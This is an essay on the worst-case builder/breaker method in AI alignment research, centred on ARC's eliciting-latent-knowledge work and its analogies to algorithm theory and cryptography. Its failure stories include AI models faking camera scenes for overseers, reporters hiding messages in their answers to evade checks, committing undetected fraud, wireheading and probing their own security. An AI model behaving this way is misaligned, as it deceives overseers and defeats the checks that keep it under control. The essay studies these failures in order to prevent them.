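The case for working to such a strict standard depends partly on the chance of meeting it. Christiano and colleagues report that their views differ, but Christiano would give "perhaps a 50% chance" that a worst-case solution to eliciting latent knowledge is possible. He gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change their whole picture of the problem. As a group, they were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard.

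He gave Filan odds of about 50-50 on a broader question: whether a good algorithm could allow something like deep learning without the result killing everyone. He also said that if the theoretical work was making no progress by the end of 2022, he would probably know and could wind it down.

The theoretical work continued with a different set of problems, according to a more recent account by one of ARC's researchers, who does not speak for the whole organisation. The original question, whether a scene looks good because it is good or because somebody has hacked the cameras, now belongs to a topic called mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to notice when a model gets a low loss for the wrong reasons. The account describes this topic as optional and mostly on the back burner, and adds that nobody has yet turned the hope into a precise mathematical conjecture. Christiano's 50% concerned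 whether a solution exists, so the failure to find one so far does not prove him wrong, but it does count against the hope of quick progress.

### Estimating how often a model will fail

ARC's plan now centres on estimating the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. ARC hopes to do this by analysing the model itself, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Researchers would record each new piece of structure that appears in the weights during training. They would give these records, which ARC calls advice, to an estimating procedure, along with a description of the inputs the model will receive.

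ARC does not want to rely on testing because tests can miss rare catastrophic behaviour. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically on one input in a billion. Developers who test it on a million inputs have only about a 0.1% chance of seeing the behaviour. If users then give the model ten billion inputs, it will behave catastrophically about ten times on average. Deliberately searching for bad inputs would help. Christiano told Filan that this is the most basic ingredient of a defence, but he considered it insufficient because bad inputs may exist and still be extremely hard to find.

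ARC calls the kind of estimate it wants "mechanistic". It has no exact definition of the word, but its rule of thumb is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen. In its example, each whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average score of all the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion.

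Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers at random and finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1, which add up to 40. An ordinary sampling estimate assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones, so it divides 40 by 1,000 and gives 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts by presuming that scores of +1 and −1 are equally common and that knowing one score doesn't help predict another. It therefore still estimates that the unchecked scores add up to zero, and divides 40 by all 2³⁰ numbers to get about 0.00000004.

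Such an estimate can be badly wrong if its presumptions are. Mathematicians have proved that the two scores are equally common in the long run, but not that they are independent. ARC holds that when a presumption fails, some structure always explains the failure, and that somebody could point it out to the estimator as advice.

This approach has produced a method for one simple type of neural network, the multilayer perceptron. On average over random weights, the method needs less computation than sampling to estimate the network's average output on random inputs to within a chosen error. ARC conjectures that for any architecture some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

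The claim is about average performance over random networks, so a breaker who finds one network on which an estimator goes badly wrong has not refuted it. But a trained network is not random, and developers need the estimate to be right for the particular network they trained. ARC's answer is to use advice to turn the worst case into an average one. For example, AlphaZero, a program that learned board games without a set of training examples, has weights that look very unusual among all possible networks. But a short program containing the games' rules and the learning algorithm could in principle reproduce those weights from a random seed, and they may be quite typical of the networks that such a program would produce.

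### What has changed in the standard

Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. ARC says that if something scrambled a network's weights in this way, analysis of the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC does not wait for evidence that training ever does this. It still responds to a possible failure much as a builder responds to a counterexample, by changing the method, so it wants to watch the whole training process instead of examining only the result. ARC also hopes that watching training will deal with knowledge that people lack, such as the obscure fact about transistors that defeated the trusted operator, because the estimator would receive the fact when the model learned it.

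ARC now applies this worst-case suspicion mainly where something has selected for a good appearance, which is where the argument about searching for weak cases supports it best. It is willing to learn from ordinary samples how often users ask for help with homework, because nothing has selected those requests to fool anyone. The only exception it mentions is deliberate data poisoning. Gradient descent, however, has optimised the model to look good to its overseers, and perhaps to deceive them.

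The new aim also changes the meaning of failure. In 2021 Christiano hoped for an algorithm whose product would never deliberately try to kill anyone. The present plan would allow a small enough probability of catastrophe, so a single bad input no longer refutes it. One could write the new promise as follows:

*For every model M that training could produce, if the estimated probability of catastrophe for M is below δ, the true probability is below δ or very close to it.*

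A counterexample would be a model that passes the estimate but is dangerous more often than δ allows. Here δ limits how often a given model fails on the inputs it meets, not how likely the breaker's story is, so a builder still could not dismiss such a model merely because it is unlikely to arise. One possible failure is therefore still enough to count against the estimator, although the model itself may now fail as often as δ allows.

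The new position may also be harder to attack for a worse reason, which is that when an estimate fails, its defenders can always say nobody has yet found the structure responsible. ARC admits that it does not fully understand what structure is, how to describe it to an estimator, or even a single non-trivial example. It says that good examples in simple models of computation would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

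## What algorithm theory and cryptography count as a failure

Christiano compares his method with theoretical computer science, where researchers often judge an algorithm by its worst-case input, even if hardly anyone will ever encounter that input. They have argued for decades about contrived counterexamples. They accept that such a counterexample refutes a general claim, but they don't always abandon the method.

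### The simplex method and its worst case

Solving a linear program means finding the largest value of a quantity, such as profit, within a list of limits. The quantity and the limits are weighted sums of the variables, so the permitted choices form a solid with flat faces, and the best choice is usually at a corner. The simplex method, in use since 1948, starts at one corner and moves along edges to better ones until no edge leads to an improvement. If several edges lead to better corners, a "pivot rule" determines which one to follow.

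In practice the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, as Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, report. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published a family of linear programs that can make the method extremely slow. Each is a slightly squashed cube. In a three-dimensional version, the task is to make *x*₃ as large as possible within these limits:

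- *x*₁ lies between 0 and 1.
- *x*₂ lies between *x*₁/4 and 1 − *x*₁/4.
- *x*₃ lies between *x*₂/4 and 1 − *x*₂/4.

The method starts at the corner where all three variables are 0. A single edge leads from there to the best corner, where *x*₃ = 1. But Bland's rule picks the first variable on a fixed list that offers any improvement, and *x*₁ comes first. The value of *x*₃ goes through 0, 1/16, 3/16, 1/4, 3/4, 13/16, 15/16 and 1, so the method visits all eight corners. In *D* dimensions, it visits all 2ᴰ corners of the cube. With 50 variables, that takes more than 10¹⁵ steps, or about 36 years at a million steps a second.

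Nobody disputes that this refutes the claim that the simplex method with Bland's rule is always fast. Theorists have since found similar examples for almost every major pivot rule. They also invented other algorithms that always run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Practitioners kept using the simplex method because they relied on its speed on the problems they had, not on every conceivable input.

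Practitioners also risked little if the simplex method turned out to be slow. On a Klee–Minty cube it takes a long time but still reaches the right answer, and a user who tires of waiting can stop it and try another algorithm. A human simulator would give the SmartVault's owners no such warning. The practitioners' tolerance is therefore a poor precedent for failures that nobody notices.

### Failures that survive a little noise

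Theorists still wanted to explain why the method works so well. They first studied its average speed on random linear programs, but real programs have a structure that random ones lack. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed a standard between the worst case and the average case, called smoothed analysis. An adversary chooses any linear program, and then chance changes every number in its limits slightly. If *T*(*x*) is the running time on input *x*, *g* is random noise and σ sets the size of the noise, the three standards are:

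- **Worst case:** the maximum over *x* of *T*(*x*).
- **Average case:** the average of *T*(*x*) over random *x*.
- **Smoothed:** the maximum over *x* of the average of *T*(*x* + σ*g*) over random *g*.

Under the smoothed standard, an isolated bad input doesn't count as a failure, because the algorithm runs fast on the inputs around it. A critic has to find an input around which the algorithm is slow on average. As the noise level σ shrinks towards zero, the standard approaches worst-case analysis. When σ is large, the adversary's choice of input barely matters, and the standard is close to average-case analysis.

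Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method meets this standard, with a running time bounded by a multiple of *d*⁵⁵*n*⁸⁶/σ³⁰ for a program with *d* variables and *n* limits. This bound is polynomial but extremely large. Bach and Huiberts reduced the bound on the number of steps to a multiple of *d*²·⁷⁵(log *n*)¹·⁷⁵/√σ when the noise is small. Making the noise 100 times smaller multiplies the guaranteed maximum by 10⁶⁰ under the first bound and by 10 under the new one. Bach and Huiberts also constructed programs on which no pivot rule can make the number of steps depend much less on the noise. Many theorists take such results to mean that an input that defeats the method stops doing so when its numbers are changed slightly.

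In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) doubt that smoothed analysis explains the simplex method's success. In most practical linear programs, fewer than one number in a thousand is nonzero, but smoothed analysis adds noise to every number, leaving no zeros. If the noise affects only the nonzero numbers, Bland's rule still takes the same exponentially long path around a noisy Klee–Minty cube. Whether the cube is brittle therefore depends partly on which kind of noise one thinks realistic.

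They also object that real data are not noisy in the way assumed in smoothed analysis. Its guarantees improve as the noise grows, yet software manuals advise users to enter data as precisely as they can. Numbers that look arbitrary may also be related in ways that matter. In one well-known practical problem, independent random changes of only 0.1% to the untidy numbers in a single constraint made the original solution violate it by an average of 150%.

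Bach and colleagues propose "by-the-book" analysis instead. They read textbooks, manuals and source code and interviewed the developers of simplex software to choose assumptions about both the inputs and the software. They then proved that the simplex method takes polynomial time on average under those assumptions. They insist on this order because a theorist who starts from the proof can pick whichever assumption makes it work and look for a justification afterwards. A builder who calls a test case unrealistic only after their proposal fails on it can be suspected of doing the same.

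### Schemes built to fail

Many cryptographic protocols use a hash function, a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short, scrambled string. To prove such a protocol secure, cryptographers often replace the hash function with a random oracle, an imaginary device that anyone can query and that answers each new query with a random string. They then put a real hash function back and hope the protocol is still secure. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, who set out this approach in 1993, warned that a proof of this kind does not guarantee the security of the real version. But many people believed such a proof at least ruled out structural flaws, so that any successful attack would have to exploit a weakness in the particular hash function.

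Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998) proved this belief false in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*. Their simplest example uses a particular hash function *f*. An honest party sends every message it receives to the oracle and reveals its secret if the answer equals *f* of the message. If answers are 256 bits long, a random oracle gives the matching answer with probability 1 in 2²⁵⁶, so the protocol is secure. When *f* replaces the oracle, every answer matches, and the party always reveals its secret.

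A defender could avoid this trap by choosing the hash function at random from a large family after the protocol is fixed. The paper's main examples still work against this defence. Roughly, the protocol treats part of an incoming message as a program and reveals its secret if the program correctly predicts the oracle's answer. No short program can predict a random oracle, but a real hash function is a short public program, so an attacker can send that program and obtain the secret. A technique for checking long computations quickly keeps the protocol efficient.

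The three cryptographers called these schemes "unnatural" and did not claim that any published scheme had the same flaw. They did show that one can alter practically any scheme in this way without making it less secure in the model. Unable to agree on what followed, they wrote separate conclusions:

- Ran Canetti considered the random oracle a bad abstraction, since a proof that uses it predicts so little about real security.
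- Oded Goldreich accepted it as a sanity check that can expose bad designs, but held that passing the check is not evidence of security. He advised leaving such proofs out of published work for the time being.
- Shai Halevi called it a very useful engineering tool and preferred standards built on schemes with such proofs to standards without them. He asked for "less artificial" examples of failure.

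Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *The Random Oracle Model*, defended the model after two decades of use. They argued that a proof's reliance on a random oracle is no evidence that the protocol has a weakness in the real world. They also gave several examples in which designers avoided random oracles to guard against contrived failures, and in doing so introduced real weaknesses that the original protocols did not have.

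This reply is compatible with the 1998 theorem. The belief that a proof in the model excludes structural flaws is a claim about every possible protocol, so one artificial counterexample is enough to refute it. Whether a particular protocol in use is secure is a separate question, and a protocol designed to fail provides little evidence about it.

Later results came closer to ordinary practice. *Random-Oracle Uninstantiability from Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, by Brzuska, Farshim and Mittelbach, showed that several prominent general-purpose constructions cannot be made secure with any real hash function, provided that a strong form of program scrambling exists. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a protocol that others had designed and used. The protocol lets a prover convince a verifier that a circuit, a computation laid out as a network of simple operations,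 gives a certain output. The verifier asks random questions that the prover cannot foresee. To avoid this exchange, designers often use the Fiat–Shamir transformation, in which the prover obtains each question by hashing the messages so far. According to *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026), the attackers can construct, for any hash function, a circuit about which the protocol accepts a false statement. They can do this because the circuit depends on the hash function and can be arranged around the questions that the hash will produce.

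Experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* called the new cases slightly less weird than the old ones but "still highly contrived", and unlikely to lead to practical attacks. In Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025), the cryptographer Yogev said he thought thieves could easily use the attack to steal money, and Canetti suggested it might be time to revisit other supposed proofs.

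The disagreement depends partly on who chooses the circuit. A bank that writes its own circuits is unlikely to write the strange one by accident, but if strangers can submit circuits, a thief has a strong reason to write it. Either way, the 2026 paper claims a proof only for the version in which the verifier asks truly random questions, and makes no claim about the version that uses a hash function.

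A breaker in ARC's game is more like the 2025 attackers than like Canetti and his colleagues. The builder designs the training method and the breaker designs only the world in which it operates, so the builder can't object that the breaker designed the method to fail, as users of ordinary schemes could in 1998. But the builder can still ask why the world would be like that, since there may be no attacker choosing it.

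### An attacker with a decryption service

Cryptographers define security against a class of adversaries, specifying how much computing power the adversary has, how it can interact with the system and what counts as success. The system is secure if every adversary in the class has only a negligible chance of succeeding. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the adversary can submit scrambled messages of its own and learn something about how they decrypt. Taken literally, this can sound far-fetched, because people do not normally decrypt messages for their enemies.

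Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (1998) showed that an attack could succeed with one bit of information per message. One vulnerable protocol was SSL 3.0, which protected web traffic. In SSL, a browser could use the server's public RSA key to encrypt the secret that would protect the rest of the session. The server decrypted it and checked whether the result had the required format. An attacker needed only to be able to tell from the server's response whether the format was right.

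In RSA, the ciphertext of a message *m* is *c* = *mᵉ* mod *N*, where *e* and *N* are public. If the attacker multiplies *c* by *sᵉ* for some number *s*, the result decrypts to *ms* mod *N*. When the server accepts the format, the attacker learns that *ms* mod *N* begins with certain fixed bytes and so lies in a narrow range. This eliminates most of the possible values of *m*. The attacker tries further values of *s* until only one value of *m* remains, which takes roughly a million messages when *N* is 1,024 bits long.

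Later versions of the RSA standard introduced a new format meant to resist such attacks. But implementations could still leak information between decrypting a message and checking it, which allowed another attack that needed far fewer messages. SSL's successor, TLS, kept the old form of RSA key exchange as an option for years. *Crypto Groundhog Day* (2022) says that TLS 1.3, which removed this option, "hopefully" put an end to Bleichenbacher's attack.

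A definition of security against chosen-ciphertext attacks covers the server's error message even if its writers never thought of error messages. Someone who refused to consider an adversary that can obtain decryptions until they had a realistic account of how it got them might have overlooked the danger. This is good evidence for defining adversaries by their abilities, and for defining those abilities generously. But it is only one case, and the examples of Koblitz and Menezes show that generosity can have drawbacks.

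### What alignment could borrow

Before applying the worst-case standard to alignment, a cryptographer would want a list of what the breaker may assume, such as how much computation the model can use, what the overseers can observe, and which mistakes count as failures. The list of difficult features in ARC's prize contest partly provided this.

Cryptographers also tolerate bad luck. An attacker might guess a 128-bit key at the first attempt, but the chance is about 3 in 10³⁹, and nobody treats this as a counterexample to the cipher. They consider every adversary in the class, however strange, and then allow each one a tiny probability of success. An alignment promise in the same style might read:

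*For every world in a stated class, the probability that training method T produces a model that fails in the sense F is below δ.*

A builder who made this promise could dismiss a failure that depended on a very unlikely event during training, but could not dismiss a world in the class as unlikely. The argument for considering every member of the class is weaker in alignment than in cryptography, where an attacker can choose the worst one.

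Smoothed analysis suggests another test, changing the details of a failure story slightly to see whether the failure remains. The human simulator does well because it would still fit the training data if the vault held a painting, if the sensor were a microphone, or if both Bayes nets were a little different. The reporter that outputs "banana" in 2022 does badly because a little regularisation should eliminate it.

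ARC's tampering example falls in between. The breaker still wins if the formula changes from 10*N* + 100 steps to 12*N* + 90, but may lose if there is a limit on how long tampering can take to undo.

### A graph can be written out in full

Someone who claims that an algorithm runs slowly on a certain graph, a set of points with connections between some of them, can list every point and connection, but nobody can list everything that happens in one of Christiano's stories about the world. Christiano concedes that this difference gives theorists a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case.

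He thinks the difference is usually one of degree. Theorists also tend to begin with a vague idea, such as a graph of two dense clusters joined by two edges, and they rarely need to write out the whole graph to see how an algorithm will behave on it. He can make the important parts of some stories exact, for example by specifying the formal language in which a model makes deductions and the order in which it searches for proofs.

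He finds a precedent in early cryptography. Researchers began by telling stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at precise definitions such as semantic security, which roughly means that seeing an encrypted message gives an eavesdropper no practical help in working out anything about its content. He admits that most of theoretical computer science leaves this informal stage quickly. He thinks alignment research has not done so partly because few alignment researchers work this way.

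The precedent gives some reason for patience, but an unfinished story is weaker evidence than an unfinished graph. Any list of points and connections describes a possible graph, but filling in a story's missing details can show that the story was impossible. Until someone has filled them in, a builder may reasonably doubt that the counterexample exists.

Smoothed analysis is also harder to transfer to alignment than the test of changing a few details suggests. A linear program is a list of numbers, so theorists can say how close two programs are and how likely each small change is. Nobody has defined either measure for stories about the world, so a builder and a breaker who disagree about whether a change is small cannot settle it by calculation. Bach and colleagues' criticism shows that even for lists of numbers, the choice of noise can determine the result.

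## How far-fetched a failure story may be

A builder and a breaker have to agree on which failure stories to admit, even when they cannot measure how much two stories differ. People who argue about alignment proposals use at least five plausibility thresholds, listed here from most lenient to strictest. Each example passes its own threshold but would fail the next one.

| Threshold | What the breaker must show | Example |
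|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | The story contains no contradiction | A thief fakes the camera picture with a signal that travels faster than light |
| Physically possible | The story also breaks no law of nature | By a fluke, training ends on a reporter that answers well except in 2022, when it says "banana" |
| Consistent with what researchers know about machine learning | Nothing they know about training or networks contradicts the story | The predictor reasons about the whole world with one enormous Bayes net |
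| Likely enough to worry about | The story also has a probability that the breaker can defend | A future system finds a way to fake the picture that no person could detect |
| Already observed | Somebody has seen it happen | A program learns to exploit a mistake in a reward that its programmers wrote by hand |

Taken literally, *Eliciting latent knowledge* uses the physical rule, which excludes only test cases that are logically inconsistent or physically impossible. In practice, Christiano and colleagues work closer to the threshold in the middle row. They also say they are open to "weird" counterexamples, "which seem plausible but unlikely". Here, "plausible" means that the story could be true for all anybody can tell. In ordinary speech it means something closer to "fairly likely", so a builder may ask for evidence that a story is likely when the breaker claimed only that it could be true.

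The middle threshold also changes over time. It allows any story that current knowledge doesn't rule out, so a new experiment can exclude a story that was previously admissible.

### Adding detail until the story breaks

Christiano counts a failure story as plausible if all its details could be filled in consistently with everything he knows about the world. Nobody can fill in every detail, so he tests a story by adding some and looking for a contradiction.

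Christiano illustrates this with a story much like the SmartVault's, in which a system that plans for high ratings gains influence in ways the raters cannot see and uses it to stage an attractive but false scene for the cameras. He then suggests details to add. The system might change configuration files in a way that opens a security hole, and send an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. It might have been asked to design a computing cluster, so that corrupting the benchmarks raises its rating. The developers might spend a tenth of their budget on new ratings of whatever the system currently proposes.

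The details of a failure story give the builder something to attack. Suppose a planner trained on human feedback learns to commit fraud. If people keep rating its latest proposals, the breaker has to explain why none of them notices the fraud as it develops. The breaker can answer that the fraud looks good at every stage, and the builder can then ask what the earliest stage looked like. Christiano thought such a failure was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain. But it was enough for him that the story didn't contradict anything he knew, and he looked for something better than plain human feedback.

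Another alignment researcher, reviewing the method for a newsletter, doubted that it rules out any failure story. The reviewer offered one that fits almost any proposal. People train a model but overlook some circumstance. The model learns a rule that works in every circumstance they considered but fails in the one they overlooked, which then arises. Without a proof that covers every circumstance, nothing anyone knows contradicts the story.

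Christiano replied that he starts from roughly that story but wants to know what about the rule and the circumstance makes the model kill people. He first describes the kind of model that training produced, one that behaves well on the training data but is lethal elsewhere. He then tries to refute his story by finding a different model that does even better on the training data, or that training would reach more easily. If he can't find one, he adds more detail. He does this only a limited number of times, since nobody could specify a billion parameters one by one, and then accepts that the story is plausible enough.

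The reviewer did not dispute this but said the method takes a fair amount of intuition, and did not feel able to apply it without Christiano's intuition. Two careful people could stop adding detail to a story at different points and reach opposite conclusions. The test is still useful because each added detail is a definite claim that a critic can check, whereas the reviewer's all-purpose story contains no such claim.

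### A model that simulates atoms

Christiano's most exotic example concerns a proposal called imitative generalisation. Gradient descent may find a model of the world that predicts well but that nobody can understand. The proposal is to search instead among models that people could understand, perhaps with AI help, and to choose one that they find believable and that lets them predict the data. If *z* is a candidate model and *x* is the data, the search looks for the *z* with the highest value of

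log P(*z*) + log P(*x* | *z*)

where P(*z*) is how probable people think *z* is, and P(*x* | *z*) is how well they could predict the data if they adopted it. The hope is that people who adopted the winning model would also be able to tell when somebody had hacked the camera.

In the failure story, the winning model describes the world as atoms and predicts everything else, including what people do, by simulating those atoms. The data are video files stored on a computer, and the files are easy to read off the simulated computer. The model can therefore predict the data without a rule for which arrangements of atoms are diamonds or robbers.

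Suppose someone adds a dictionary that does state whether the diamond is in the room, and that specifying the dictionary takes 1,000 yes-or-no choices, each equally likely to go either way. This makes the model 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less probable and does not improve its predictions, because the model could already predict every pixel. The search therefore leaves the dictionary out, and people end up with a model that forecasts the video perfectly but gives them no way to ask whether the diamond is there.

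This story turned out to be inconsistent. The computer running the simulation is part of the world, so it would have to simulate itself. To forecast the next second atom by atom, it would have to work out everything its own atoms do during that second, including making the forecast, and finish before the second was over.

Christiano treated this as a temporary relief, because a modified story avoids the contradiction by not requiring a computer to simulate itself. In this version, the model reasons about parts of the world in an approximate, high-level way, as any real model must, but its concepts are finer than human ones, or simply alien. It still predicts the data without using the human concept of a diamond, so a dictionary would still use resources without improving its predictions.

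The repair makes the story easier to dispute. In the first version, it is obvious why human concepts never appear, since everything follows from the atoms. In the second, the breaker has to suppose that the model's shortcuts are unlike the ones people use, and a builder could argue that good shortcuts tend to resemble each other. Christiano allowed that further refinement might reveal another inconsistency, but after some thought he judged the failure "probably something that could actually happen". *Eliciting latent knowledge* contains a similar story, in which the best Bayes net for prediction may discard familiar variables such as "diamond". It might also keep the variables but change their meaning, which Christiano and colleagues consider just as bad, or worse if people don't notice.

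Christiano included the example partly to show how loosely he is willing to use the word "plausible". He finds it extremely hard to tell a story that is both fully concrete and realistic, so he expects stories to become strange as he fills in the details. He accepts the strangeness until a story contradicts some clear assumption about reality that a proposal might want to rely on. He then wants people to state the assumption and explain why a proposal's failure doesn't count when a story violates it. He may adopt the assumption and throw out every story that violates it. His example is the "strategy-stealing assumption", which is roughly that aligned AI systems can copy whatever strategies unaligned ones use to gain influence. In the notation for a proposal's promise, adopting an assumption removes some worlds from *W*, but because the assumption is stated openly, a critic can dispute it.

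### Stories that worst-case critics leave out

The "banana" reporter is logically and physically possible, and it fits the training data perfectly if all the data come from before 2022. A breaker allowed to use counterexamples like this could defeat any method that learns from examples by taking the good model the builder hopes for and adding an exception for some date after the last example.

Christiano and colleagues leave such cases out and rely on regularisation to handle them. In a footnote they add that no one can expect a reporter to generalise at all without some regularisation, or some hypothesis about the kind of model gradient descent tends to learn. Their examples of regularisation are early stopping, which ends training before the model has fitted every quirk of the data, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

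Christiano and colleagues treat the human simulator as a more serious counterexample than the banana reporter. The banana reporter would be simpler, fit the data just as well and answer honestly without its exception for 2022, but no similar deletion turns a human simulator into a direct translator. Later in the report they try several regularisers against the human simulator and find a counterexample to each.

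The reason for excluding the banana reporter is a belief about what training does, and that belief doesn't follow from logic or physics. Once the breaker's side has relied on one such belief, the builder can fairly ask to rely on others that are supported by evidence.

Christiano and colleagues also set aside a realistic failure. People who label thousands of videos will make some mistakes, and mistakes favour the human simulator, but the report concentrates on error-free data. One reason is that there are many plausible ways to make errors so rare that none remain in the training set. Another is that a method that robustly learns the direct translator from perfect data would probably also tolerate a few mistakes.

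Christiano and colleagues keep one failure story that they concede is somewhat strained. In it, a reporter trained on the trusted operator's labels misses a plan that exploits an obscure fact about transistors. If the reporter is in effect predicting what a human operator would say, it has to treat the exploit as something the operator found by sheer luck. They admit that this is not the most likely explanation of such a plan. A likelier one might be that somebody has killed the operator and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions. They keep the story because training will not have included anything so improbable, and the reporter could quite plausibly generalise in this way.

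Whether they admit a story therefore has little to do with how likely it is. They leave out a very unlikely failure and a very likely one because they expect to be able to fix both. That is a sensible way to choose a research problem, but a developer about to deploy a system would need to account for the labelling mistakes.

The builder and the breaker are also held to different standards of realism. If the breaker supposes that people reason with a Bayes net, the builder cannot object that real people don't. But if the builder finds a method that works for such people, the breaker can then suppose that people reason in some other way. Christiano does limit the breaker by ruling out stories in which the model fails because it is too weak, for instance because it cannot use language or has no rough understanding of what people want.

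### What a further assumption was worth

In its 2022 contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had to judge how far-fetched counterexamples were. It paid $274,000 to 56 of the 197 proposals it received, with 32 prizes averaging about $7,800 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. ARC described counterexamples to the main families of winning proposals as well as to the others, so a strict worst-case judge would have failed them all. Many of the proposals differed in how much the breaker had to assume to defeat them, and ARC gave prizes to some that failed only under a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world".

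| What the proposal did | What the breaker supposed | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses that state as a random seed to pick any world that fits the video | Honourable mention |
| Penalised reporters that somebody could easily turn into predictors of human behaviour | The reporter is a human simulator, scrambled so that nobody can adapt it | Honourable mention |
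| Rewarded reporters whose answers help a second AI | The reporter hides information in its phrasing | Honourable mention |
| Did the same, but stripped out phrasing and checked answers for consistency | The reporter can cheaply hide information in its choice of a possible world | Prize |
| Compressed the predictor's state so that nobody could reconstruct the video from it | Some cheap trick approximates the best compression, which works by simulating a human | Prize |

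The story in the fourth row went through the same stages as the story about atoms. ARC began with an extreme case, in which the reporter hides its messages in claims about the dark side of the moon, which are unconnected to any other answer. It conceded that people could fix this by not asking irrelevant questions. It then argued that answers to more ordinary questions can carry hidden messages too. For example, where tampering is possible, the video alone doesn't settle whether it has happened, so the reporter can hide a message in its answer to that question.

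ARC was less sure about the last row. The simplest form of the cheat requires the reporter to list every possible world, which no computer could do, and ARC did not know whether a feasible form exists in general. ARC expected a real compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others.

This grading measures progress without requiring anyone to estimate a probability. Each time a builder forces the breaker to add an assumption, the method fails in fewer worlds. But a developer should worry more about a failure story with two assumptions that nearly always hold than about one with a single assumption that hardly ever does, and the number of assumptions depends on how someone divides up the story. The grades also depend on when ARC thought of each counterexample. Proposals defeated by the random-seed trick earned only an honourable mention because ARC had already listed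 it as a counterexample. If an entrant had forced ARC to invent the trick during the contest, the same proposal might have won a prize.

### Foreseeable difficulties and unlimited power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out two standards on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. They differ from ARC's and from each other.

Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* (2015) defends predicting problems before anyone has seen them. Yudkowsky argues that an AI may behave well until its abilities pass some threshold and badly afterwards. In some cases it will not have formed any bad intention beforehand, so even perfect insight into its earlier thoughts would give no warning. Researchers who wait to observe a failure would then see it too late. He adds that his argument holds if even one of the predicted sudden changes is real.

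This argument is a reason not to require an observed failure, but it doesn't settle how much weight an unobserved one deserves. Yudkowsky is talking about difficulties that one can "strongly foresee", which is a stricter standard than ARC sets for its breaker. Christiano and colleagues say that their method is related to his, but that they are more open to unlikely cases and do not claim that their method is necessary for aligning powerful AI.

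A commenter on the article complained that many predicted difficulties come without any explicit model, which applies to both. For example, the commenter wrote, nobody had clearly described an AI with particular abilities that would cause a catastrophe because of our poor understanding of self-referential reasoning (reasoning about one's own reasoning). Such a description would show exactly what the problem was and that it might be critical. ARC's demand for a concrete test case addresses this complaint, and it may be more useful to a builder than any estimate of likelihood.

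Yudkowsky's other standard allows a scenario that isn't even physically possible. In Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, last revised by him and others in 2016, he asks developers to suppose that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome. If its code would then lead to catastrophe, he wants them to treat this as a bug, even if they are sure the AI will never have such powers.

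Yudkowsky compares the AI with a rocket. Suppose NASA found that its software would crash, and the engines explode, whenever four planets lined up. Its engineers would fix the program even if the next such alignment was a hundred years away, since a program that fails there is probably mishandling some more general case. In the same way, he would have the AI itself detect any gain in ability that nobody has approved, and stop. Relying on programmers to notice sudden gains and press a pause button assumes they have time to react. He would still add precautions based on what the AI can realistically do, such as blocking its radio signals, but only as a second line of defence.

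A far-fetched failure story works well as a counterexample when its cause also produces failures in ordinary cases. Yudkowsky's best example is an AI that searches for ways to get past its security. He counts the search as the bug, even if the developers are confident that it will find nothing. In other cases, the strange scenario may be the only one in which anything goes wrong, just as a rocket that works normally would still melt inside the sun. Engineers don't redesign the rocket for that reason. If a breaker relies on an impossible scenario, the builder can reasonably ask for a more ordinary one in which the same flaw does harm.

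Christiano made a similar objection in the comments on the test. He considered a system made of many parts, and asked whether it must stay safe even if one part becomes vastly more capable than the others. He thought this would be nice to have but ambitious. He said that whether it was worth designing for depended on how plausible such large gaps were, and he didn't expect them to arise unnoticed in normal operation. Yudkowsky answered that the designers should have made the system detect the gap and shut down. Christiano was defending a design by arguing that its failure case was unlikely, a reply that ARC's rules later denied to the builder. But he added that one can say fairly precisely how large a gap is safe. A builder who can do that can offer a definite condition instead of a general impression that trouble is unlikely.

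### Unlikely stories and probable conclusions

Abram Demski, in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022), shows how the game works when the builder claims only that a plan will probably succeed. He says outsiders often misread the warning that a trained agent might "wirehead", meaning seize control of its own reward signal, as a confident prediction that it will. The breaker claims only that reward signals cannot rule this out. Demski notes some evidence of such behaviour in practice, but says he would worry about highly capable systems even if nobody had ever observed it.

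He gives the breaker two jobs, and a story's likelihood matters mainly for one of them. When the breaker attacks an assumption, the counterexample must be probable enough to make the assumption less certain than the builder needs. When the breaker attacks the reasoning, a consistent example in which every assumption holds but the outcome is still bad exposes a gap, however odd the example is. The builder must then fill the gap with a better argument or another assumption. If the builder thinks only an unlikely event could cause the failure, the new assumption can be that the event won't happen, and both sides can discuss how likely the event is.

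Suppose the builder needs an assumption to hold with 99% probability. A counterexample with a 0.5% chance does not rule that out. But Demski points out that one counterexample often suggests others of the same kind, which may be "collectively too probable to dismiss". Three mutually exclusive stories at 0.5% each would lower the assumption's probability to at most 98.5%. The breaker may not need to spell out the other two if it is obvious how to construct them.

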